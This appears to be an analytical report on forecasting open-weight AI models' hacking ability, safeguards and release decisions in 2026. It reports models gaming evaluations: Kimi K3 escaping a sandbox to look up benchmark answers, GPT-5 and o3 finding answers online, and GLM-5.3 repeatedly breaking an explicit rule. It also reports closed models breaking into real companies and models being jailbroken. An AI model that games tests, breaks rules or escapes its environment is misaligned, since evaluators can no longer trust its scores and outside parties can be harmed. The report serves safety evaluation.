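Safety documentation varies widely outside China. OpenAI's study of maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss is still the most useful example, because it tested what an attacker could do with the weights. Reflection's report on Beam has about 40 pages on safety, covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, hijacking and child safety, with pre-release tests by the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular. Google's 2025 model card for Gemma 3 describes safety improvements over earlier Gemma models but doesn't give the rates,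 so forecasters can't use it to predict the next model's rates.

Several companies also publish separate classifiers that hosts can run alongside a model. Mistral's Shieldstral checks text and images against rules written in plain language. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma do similar work, and Nvidia has released both a classifier and data for training one. Forecasters can infer almost nothing from these tools about whether the developer's main model will refuse a request or resist hijacking when it runs without them.

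Documents are probably a better guide to whether a developer will test its next model than to how that model will perform on the test. To predict results, a forecaster needs scores from the same test on successive models. Beam's 88.9% could be the first score in such a series if Reflection repeats the test on its second model.

### Kimi K3 looks up the answers

In August 2026, the American firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment and onto the open internet. A mistake in the network settings had left the internet connection open. Frontier ran the test using underlying software made by AISI, though the Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* describes the environment itself as developed by AISI.

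Frontier was testing K3's skill at defending systems. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that K3 detected the internet connection, found the benchmark's published answers online and used them instead of solving the problems. It didn't attack anyone. Frontier's researchers called the behavior "specification gaming", or pursuing the score in a way the tester didn't intend.

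A refusal test could not have predicted this, because Frontier had not asked for anything harmful. A model that refuses every request for malware might still look up the answers to a legitimate exercise.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, went further, saying that K3's use of the loophole suggested it lacked the internal guardrails of other models, as eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports. Earlier evidence conflicts with this view. When CAISI reviewed its records of 40 Cybench hacking exercises, it found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a task by finding the answer online and one of o3 doing so, NIST reports. It found none for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. A forecaster relying on the jailbreak results would have expected DeepSeek's models to be the ones that cheated.

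Four cases are too few to rank developers, and CAISI didn't run every model the same number of times. The DeepSeek models may also have been too weak to find the shortcut. If so, this kind of cheating could become more common as open-weight models improve, whether or not their refusal rates change.

Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did worse things that summer, leaving their test environments and breaking into real companies. Frontier points out that these models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards, whereas anyone could download K3. AISI also reported an incident in its own tests of closed models. It said the incident was not an escape, because it had deliberately allowed internet access, but that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

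Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 is better evidence of poor conduct than K3's escape, because the test included an explicit rule. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Irregular advises companies to test how reliably a model like this follows restrictions before giving it more access. There is no comparable result for GLM-5.2, so it is unclear whether Z.ai's models have become better or worse at obeying rules.

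### How many releases support a forecast

The most consistent finding is that open-weight models accept hacking work. Testers have reported on this for gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and none of the five refused consistently. A simple rule for such short records, due to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance that the next case will be different as

(exceptions so far + 1) / (cases so far + 2)

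which here is 1/7, or about 14%. The true number of independent cases is below five, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so the estimate should probably be a little higher. The developer's own record adds little here, because the forecast would be nearly the same for any of these companies.

Track records are more useful for predicting how easily a model can be manipulated. DeepSeek's R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro, released over about eleven months, were all easy to jailbreak, so it is reasonable to expect the same of its next model unless DeepSeek announces a change. Z.ai has one good result on hijacking, from GLM-5.2, and no later published result to compare it with. Moonshot's record is even thinner, since K2.6 was in CAISI's July comparison but K3 has no hijacking result.

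Refusal of openly harmful requests carried over from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, but that is only one pair of models, released two months apart. Testers have not judged the conduct of any two models from the same open-weight developer on the same test. A forecaster can warn that the next capable agent may take shortcuts, but can't yet say that one company's models will do so more often than another's.

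## What can be learned between announcement and publication

When a developer announces a model before publishing its weights, forecasters have a few days or weeks to study the model itself as well as its predecessors. Only some kinds of evidence usually become available in that time.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | When it usually appears | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
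| Code changes in inference libraries | Shortly before launch | Architecture and hardware needs | Nothing about skill or safeguards |
| Anonymous models on public sites | Before launch | A first impression of ability | Testers don't know the developer or the version |
| The developer's benchmark table | At launch | Many scores at once | The developer chooses the tests and settings |
| Independent tests through an API | Within days of launch | A check on the developer's scores | Testers can't modify the model |
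| Government tests | A week to a month after launch | Dangerous skills, sometimes on private tests | They may come too late |
| Technical paper | With the launch or the weights | How the developer trained the model | The developer decides what to disclose |

The most trustworthy evidence, from independent and government testers, tends to come late.

People run open-weight models with inference libraries such as vLLM and llama.cpp. A new architecture needs new code in these libraries, and developers often contribute it publicly before launch so that the model works on the first day. The code is hard to fake because it has to run, but it reveals little about what the model can do. GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's architecture, so it should have needed little new code, and someone watching the libraries would have had no warning of the jump in its ability to build exploits.

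Papers contain more about training but may come too late for a pre-release forecast. Moonshot AI named two new parts of Kimi K3's architecture, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, on the model's Hugging Face page before the weights were available. The detailed technical report came out only with the weights on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 cites only a paper about the earlier GLM-5.

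Developers sometimes offer an unreleased model under a made-up name to see how people like it. In August 2026, a model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Z.ai then confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller relative of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anyone could test Ox Alpha, but a forecaster who mistook it for Z.ai's next flagship would have expected the flagship to handle images, when GLM-5.3 accepts only text.

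Outside firms can start testing a model as soon as its API opens. While Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights, Artificial Analysis gave the model 60 points on its index, level with Kimi K3 and three points behind Claude Opus 5. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 also came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects. These results supported Z.ai's claims about coding, but neither test measured hacking, the skill that had led Z.ai to delay the weights.

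### Kimi K3: results four days before the weights

On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot opened K3's API, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the hosted model. The results were public for four days before anyone could download the weights.

The institutes used ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models, average |
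|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model ran arbitrary code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes concluded that K3 was the better of the two open-weight models but significantly worse than the best closed ones. The closed models ran without their system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have seen weaker performance from them.

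K3 completed an average of 17 steps, but in one of its ten attempts it completed the whole network attack within the limit of 100 million tokens. Four public closed models had also completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes took K3's success as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

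One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10% and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Retrying should be harder on a real network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's failure to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws is firmer evidence, though a model that could do it on 7% of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20.

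### The limits of testing a hosted model

K3's hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. That estimate had a wider margin of error than their estimates for models they had tested in more areas.

Testers who use any API also can't retrain the model to measure its worst-case capability. They can't be sure it is the model the developer will publish, because a host can add filters, run a compressed copy or change the model at any time. CAISI avoided this uncertainty with GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded weights on its own servers, and it warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Private test questions sent through a developer's API may also become visible to the developer, which gives a government a reason to hold back its best tests.

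K3 might also have got further with a higher token limit, since AISI has found that giving agents more compute changes their measured capability.

NIST marks the K3 assessment as updated on 12 August but gives no list of changes. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported the same main figures in July, so the revision didn't change the conclusion. The updated page still describes the open-weight release as a future event and has no results from the downloaded weights.

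K3 scored much closer to the best closed models on general tests than on hacking tests. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. This explanation is plausible but untested. The gap can't reflect a general limit on open-weight models, because GLM-5.3 soon did much better on exploits with about the same general ability.

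In *Import AI 465*, published three days before the results, Clark (2026) offered the broader explanation that open-weight models can look very strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. K3's results fit his explanation and the distillation account equally well.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai promised to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's controls during the two weeks before it released the model's weights. Selected security partners would evaluate the model first, in "controlled settings", according to the launch post as quoted by traeai. Axios' report on the plan doesn't name the partners.

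Z.ai published much more about what its models could do than about their safeguards. It gave GLM-5.3's hacking scores at launch and opened a website claiming that GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The value of such totals depends on how many of the flaws have been confirmed. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that in the paper introducing the CyberGym benchmark, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

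The weights came out on 28 August, as promised. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, contains no safety results from the partners or from Z.ai. Its hacking scores are the same as at launch, but that doesn't prove that the model was unchanged, since Z.ai may have reused the table. Without a published comparison of the safeguards before and after the hold, outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai strengthened them. If it did, Fasano and colleagues still got past them with simple techniques in September.

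The hold also did not cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model with 320 billion parameters. Z.ai published its weights under the permissive MIT licence while still holding back GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3-Flash later built an exploit for about $20 in Anthropic's test, so attackers could download a useful model before the two weeks were over.

### How far to discount a developer's claims

Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, its private software test, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI's scores show where Z.ai's claim held up. The last column gives the ratio of Opus 4.8's odds of success to GLM-5.2's, treating each score as a probability.

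| CAISI's test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 2.2 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 2.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking, public) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 1.4 |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 2.3 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on science but was well behind on software. The gap was 19 percentage points on the private software test and 12 on the public one, but the odds ratio was the same on both. CAISI's results therefore give little reason to think that GLM-5.2 benefited more than Opus 4.8 from having seen public questions. Z.ai's claim about "standard coding benchmarks" may have been accurate for the ones Z.ai chose, but it was a poor guide to coding ability in general.

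A ratio of 2.2 corresponds to about 135 points on CAISI's scale. A forecaster could subtract that much the next time Z.ai compares a model's coding to that of a leading closed model, but a correction based on one claim is very rough. It also wouldn't suit every kind of claim, since Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench held up well when others tested the model's ability to build exploits. Z.ai sells its models mainly for coding, so it has more reason to present its coding results favorably.

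The small print under a benchmark table can be more useful than a fixed discount. In Z.ai's notes on GLM-5.3, three details affect the comparisons:

- **Time limits:** On ExploitGym, Z.ai converted time into tokens using each model's usual speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In the same number of hours, GLM-5.3 could therefore produce nearly three times as much text.
- **Different testers:** Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench using Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness. Its figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 are identical to those from AISI and CAISI, so it probably copied them, and part of the difference may come from the tools.
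- **Checks for cheating:** On two software benchmarks, Z.ai replaced some of the original checks with inspection by a language model, because it said the originals rejected legitimate work.

None of this shows that Z.ai acted dishonestly, and it deserves credit for disclosing the settings. But a forecaster should put more weight on GLM-5.3's gain over GLM-5.2 than on small differences between companies' scores in the same table.

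### A worked update

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a forecast from a developer's track record with a new test:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true / chance of the result if it is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, a model is either as good at hacking as its developer's record suggests or 200 points better on CAISI's scale. From the record, a forecaster gives the ordinary model an 80% chance and the stronger one 20%, so the old odds of the stronger model are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25.

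An independent firm then runs ten hacking tasks through the API. The firm has chosen tasks that the ordinary model would solve half the time, so the stronger model would solve each one 76% of the time. The model solves eight. If the tasks are independent, the chance of exactly eight successes is

- for the stronger model: 45 × 0.76⁸ × 0.24² = 0.29
- for the ordinary model: 45 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.044

where 45 is the number of ways to choose which eight tasks the model solves. The likelihood ratio is about 6.6, so the new odds are 0.25 × 6.6 = 1.64, and the probability of the stronger model rises from 20% to 62%. Other results would have led to different forecasts.

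| Tasks solved out of ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 34% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 62% |
| 9 | 21 | 84% |

Even a ten-task test can change a forecast a great deal, but so can one more or one fewer success, so a forecaster would want a longer test. The calculation also assumes that the test was sound. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that it wasn't, for instance because the hosted model wasn't the one the developer would publish, and that every score from zero to ten would then be equally likely. The chances of eight successes become 0.8 × 0.29 + 0.2 × 1/11 = 0.25 for the stronger model and 0.053 for the ordinary one. The likelihood ratio falls to 4.7 and the new probability to 54%.

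The same formula applies to a developer's claim. If the developer picks which tests to publish, it might publish an equally impressive result 80% of the time with the stronger model and 40% of the time with the ordinary one. The ratio would then be only 2, and the forecast would rise from 20% to 33%. Discounting a claim therefore means estimating how often the developer would have made it even with the ordinary model. If the independent firm only repeats the developer's public test, its result shouldn't count in full on top of the claim, since both could be wrong for the same reason.

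### Is there time for the results to matter?

CAISI published its results before the weights for only one of three important releases in the summer of 2026.

| Model | Announced | Weights published | CAISI's first results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 16 June | 17 July, 31 days after the weights |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 27 July | 23 July, 4 days before the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 28 August | 17 September, 20 days after the weights |

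The assessment found K3 well behind the best closed models, which gave Moonshot little reason to change its plans, so the case doesn't show whether a worrying result would have stopped a release. GLM-5.3 would have been a better test, but the government results came too late.

Testers can do some useful work in a few days, because an existing set of questions with a grading method is quick to run. Scale AI developed one such set, DualChem, with CAISI (now CAISSI). It contains 600 chemistry questions on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, and Scale has already run about 30 models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Long simulated attacks take more time, and adversarial fine-tuning by outsiders requires the weights.

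Reading the records of what a model did also takes time. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, so a hurried score may need correcting. CAISI dated its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 to 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later. At that pace, a hold would need to last about a month for the public to see the results before the weights are published.

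Most developers also do too little testing of their own. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none. A longer hold would give developers time for this testing, though only if they plan to do it. Since developers can't recall the weights after release, a delay of a few weeks seems justified for a model with new dangerous skills.

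The case against longer holds is that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made this point about defenders in a July letter, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The letter opposed a ban, which is much more severe than a delay, and some of the companies sell or publish open-weight models or the chips that run them. Their point still applies to staged release, since early access reaches only the partners a developer chooses.

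A hold also doesn't prevent misuse if attackers can use the model through an API with safeguards as weak as K3's, though the developer can at least ban their accounts.

A short hold also doesn't give defenders much more time. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking, and two more weeks would lengthen it by only about 7 to 12%. Defenders would benefit more from those weeks if they used them to fix flaws that the new model has found, as Z.ai's early access for security partners could allow.

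Longer holds make sense when early tests suggest that a model is a large advance in a dangerous skill, but probably not for every open-weight release. Setting the publication date in advance weakens even a long hold. Moonshot had a countdown clock running while the institutes tested K3, and Z.ai announced its two-week limit before its partners had finished their evaluations. A developer could instead say beforehand which results would postpone the release, and give government testers the weights in confidence before the announcement. Then even a two-week hold might be long enough for a bad result to change the decision.

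## Whether the weights will be published, and in what form

In November 2026, Alibaba launched its new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights to itself. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the model's abilities, but assumed that Alibaba would publish it, would have been wrong about what attackers could download. A forecast of downloadable capability needs two numbers:

chance that a dangerous capability becomes downloadable = chance that a developer reaches it × chance that the developer publishes it once it has

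The second number has to apply specifically to dangerous models, because a developer that has published all of its harmless models may still hesitate to publish one that can write exploits.

Suppose each developer has a 60% chance of building a model with some dangerous skill in the next year. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Chance that the skill becomes downloadable |
|---|---|
| One developer, 90% likely to publish | 54% |
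| One developer, 40% likely to publish | 24% |
| Three developers, each 90% likely to publish | 90% |
| Three developers, each 40% likely to publish | 56% |
| Three developers, two at 40% and one at 90% | 73% |

Greater caution cuts the risk by more than half when there is one developer, but by much less when there are three, because attackers need only one of them to publish. The table treats the three as independent, but real developers learn from each other and often answer to the same government, so they are more likely to succeed together or hold back together.

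Developers also have options between publishing the full weights and withholding them. They can publish a version with some skills reduced, or only the smaller models in a series. A forecast should give each of these options its own probability.

### The models missing from the record

Withheld models also distort estimates of how often models are dangerous. Suppose developers build 20 models, ten of them dangerous, and publish nine of the harmless ones and three of the dangerous ones. Someone who counts only published models finds that three of 12, or 25%, are dangerous, when the true share is 50%. Multiplying 25% by the 30% chance that a developer publishes a dangerous model gives a 7.5% chance that the next model will be both dangerous and published. The correct figure is 15%. The 7.5% is too low because it counts the withholding of dangerous models twice, once in the 25% and again in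 the 30%.

The measured lag has the same weakness, since it grows when companies stop publishing their best models. A theft or a change of policy could then release several months of progress at once. Forecasters can avoid most of this problem by including a developer's API-only models in its capability record and recording separately which models it published.

### Past practice, money and distance from the frontier

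Several large companies have changed their practice on publishing weights, so a developer's past releases are an imperfect guide to its next decision. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then replaced Llama in April 2026 with a proprietary model, Muse Spark, as Axios reported. Four months later it published an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss but kept its strongest models closed. Alibaba's record was already mixed, but *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the new model with earlier Qwen flagships whose weights were open. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) quotes Alibaba's promise that smaller open-weight Qwen4 models will come "soon", with no sizes, licence or date.

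All three companies still publish some weights or promise to, so asking whether a company releases open models is not much use. A forecaster should ask about the particular model, especially if it is the flagship.

Developers make some of these decisions for financial reasons. Lambert argues in Interconnects that economics alone determines the supply of open models, and he expected Chinese open-weight developers to start having trouble raising funds as early as late 2026. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a Chinese start-up might publish anyway because the attention helps it find investors and staff, and because a company short of chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. Alibaba has less need of this help because it runs a large cloud business, designs its own chips and, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship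 AI model in riposte to US rivals*, plans to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032. It can sell access to Qwen4-Max itself, and publishing the weights would let rival hosts sell access too. On business grounds, Alibaba was more likely than Moonshot or DeepSeek to keep its flagship's weights private, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

Distance from the frontier also affects whether a company publishes its weights. A company far behind can't charge much for access, so it gives up little by publishing. A model close to the frontier is worth more and is more dangerous, which gives its developer more reason to withhold the weights. Alibaba, which claims that Qwen4-Max beats Claude Fable 5.1 on coding benchmarks, fits this pattern, but Moonshot AI is an exception. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promises the full weights of its newest model by 4 November and reports that the model scores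 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

A dated promise like that is probably better evidence than any of the above. Moonshot published Kimi K3 on the promised day, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.3 after its two-week hold. But with only two kept promises to go on, Laplace's rule still gives the next one a 25% chance of being broken.

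### China's draft export controls

The law can override all of this. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions. Of the 23 that concern AI, the draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

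A large model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any of three thresholds. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, analysed these thresholds.

| Threshold | Chinese models that meet it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations of training compute | None released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ | Misses strong models that use few of their parameters for each token |
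| 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models | A developer can stop just short of it |
| Top ten in the world | Depends on the ranking | Could mean overall performance, one specialised skill, volume of use, safety or training efficiency |

Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it would meet the second threshold. It might also meet the third, because Alibaba says it ranks sixth on Code Arena, a coding leaderboard. Kimi K3.1 Pro would also meet the size threshold.

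Developers that need a licence may still be able to publish their weights. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted the commerce ministry's answers about the draft in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Serving foreign users through an API, app or website would not count as exporting the model. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count, though a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Developers who open-source AI technology would also get automatic licences, more or less as soon as they file. The controls would not cover technology that is already public.

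As drafted, the rules would let a company publish a very large model after some paperwork. The likely exception is a model covered by the list of banned exports, which includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure. Automatic licences presumably wouldn't help, because companies can't get a licence for a banned export. A developer whose model might fall under the ban therefore has a good reason to reduce its offensive capabilities before publishing.

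The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list appears, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass into foreign ownership. Jincheng Tongda & Neal cite licensing model weights as an example. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form also includes questions about exports made without a contract, which may be how the ministry intends to cover open releases.

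The rule has not stopped such releases so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a 22 October post from an account run by China's state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. That took six days at most. But the post is a state outlet's account of two successes, and a company that faced delays would have little reason to publicize them.

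The comment period on the controls closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still treated them as a draft on 17 November, as did Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on 20 November. Akin's article calls the scope "unsettled", but it may have been written earlier, because it describes the comments as still due. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. A burst of releases in late 2026 would therefore be a poor basis for forecasting releases in 2027.

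### What Beijing may want

In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry explains the controls by saying that China wants to keep AI under human control while encouraging open source. Others see the controls as a bid for leverage. ChinaTalk observes that Beijing has lately used the same list for technologies the rest of the world depends on, such as rare-earth processing. Charles Li of the security firm TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats its models' hacking ability as a strategic asset.

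The columnist Catherine Thorbecke takes a middle position in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, arguing that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it could. Webster had argued in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He thought hacking threats to China's own interests could push it toward control, but doubted that fear of dissidents using open models would. In July, the China scholar Mark Witzke told Shen (2026) that China might come to find models like Mythos too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

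These readings lead to different forecasts. If Beijing mainly fears misuse, it should object to models that are strong at hacking, whoever wants them. If it mainly wants leverage, approvals should slow during disputes with the United States. The quick registrations in October fit both Thorbecke's reading and the ministry's, so they are little help in choosing between them. The first attempt to publish a model that is above a threshold and clearly good at building exploits would be far more informative.

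Beijing could also allow downloads but make the models harder to use. Alex Colville, an analyst quoted in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), expects that the new requirements could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and global cloud providers. Many users depend on these providers to run the largest models.

European and American rules restrict publication less. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, but they may still publish the weights. The largest Chinese models exceed the EU's compute threshold but are well below China's own.

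The US Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly the department can restrict a particular model, but its general rules have loosened. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that on 19 November the department formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had controlled exports of large closed models' weights but exempted published weights. In the same announcement, the department tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. If Webster is right that a shortage of chips encourages companies to publish, the new controls could push some Chinese companies towards open weights even while slowing their training.

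### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

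The failure rate therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. The odds of success fell by a factor of about 2.2, or 140 points if Moonshot's test behaved like CAISI's scale. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the best closed models took roughly two and a half months to gain that much. The reduction is real but small, and K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than K3.

Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a loose limit. If the absolute frontier includes restricted closed models such as Mythos 5, an open-weight model could stay within the limit and still greatly improve what attackers can download.

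Tencent followed on 4 November with Hy4. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company trained Hy4 on defensive work, such as identifying and fixing flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping with break-ins, and judged that it couldn't meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The claim about higher risk needs a baseline, but Tencent offered no scores like Moonshot's. In its launch announcement, Tencent said it planned to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days".

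GLM-5.3 is a reason to doubt that Tencent's distinction will hold. Z.ai said it had trained the model to find flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them rose much more than its skill at finding them. A model trained only for defence may therefore still gain considerable offensive ability.

Both companies' claims rested on internal tests at launch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that nobody outside Moonshot can check its numbers until the weights appear, but outsiders could already run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench through the API and compare its score with K3's 32.2%. Even with the weights, they couldn't confirm the size of the reduction, because Moonshot has kept the stronger version to itself. A testing institute would need private access to both versions to do that.

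Moonshot must have made this decision before the draft export controls appeared. It announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft, which is too short a time to filter data and retrain such a large model. Ding and Anderson's report partly credits the controls. The ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known what was coming, or it may have worried about hacking for its own reasons.

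### Could someone restore the missing skills?

K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. If K3 learned about hacking from its original training text, filtering the later data can't have removed that knowledge. Moonshot seems to have withheld mostly practice at hacking.

An attacker would then have to give the model hacking practice. OpenAI's extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, which suggests that a modest effort would fail. But large-scale post-training raised GLM-5.3's exploit scores enormously, which suggests that a company or state with enough practice environments could succeed. A lone criminal probably couldn't, but could download the trained model if someone shared it.

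Many attackers won't bother to restore the removed capabilities, since K3.1 Pro as released is already better at hacking than K3. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. His assessment seems about right for casual misuse. For a well-funded attacker, a forecaster should start from the 90.5% figure and lower it somewhat to account for the difficulty of getting back to that level.

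### What the old record is still worth

Before October, forecasters had good reason to make extra allowance for surprisingly high hacking scores. For Moonshot and Tencent, they now need to allow for surprisingly low scores too, because general ability no longer implies the same hacking skill in the published model. The older results still help predict what these companies can build, and Moonshot's 90.5% belongs with them. Its 81.0% should be recorded separately, as the only result of its kind so far.

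Three companies changed course within four weeks, but they probably faced the same pressures, so this is closer to one observation than to three. It is also too early to know whether the change will last, and with so little evidence, a single release can change a forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Alibaba has adopted a lasting policy of closed flagships and a 40% chance that Qwen4-Max was an exception. If the next flagship has a 10% chance of open weights in the first case and an 80% chance in the second, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38%. If that flagship is also closed, Bayes' rule raises the chance of a lasting policy to 87%, and the forecast for the following flagship falls by half, to 19%.

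Restraint by these three companies also doesn't stop others from publishing capable models. DeepSeek reportedly kept publishing weights after the draft controls appeared, and its open-weight model did well in Vals' hacking tests in November. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak or can't access Qwen4-Max can use DeepSeek's model instead.
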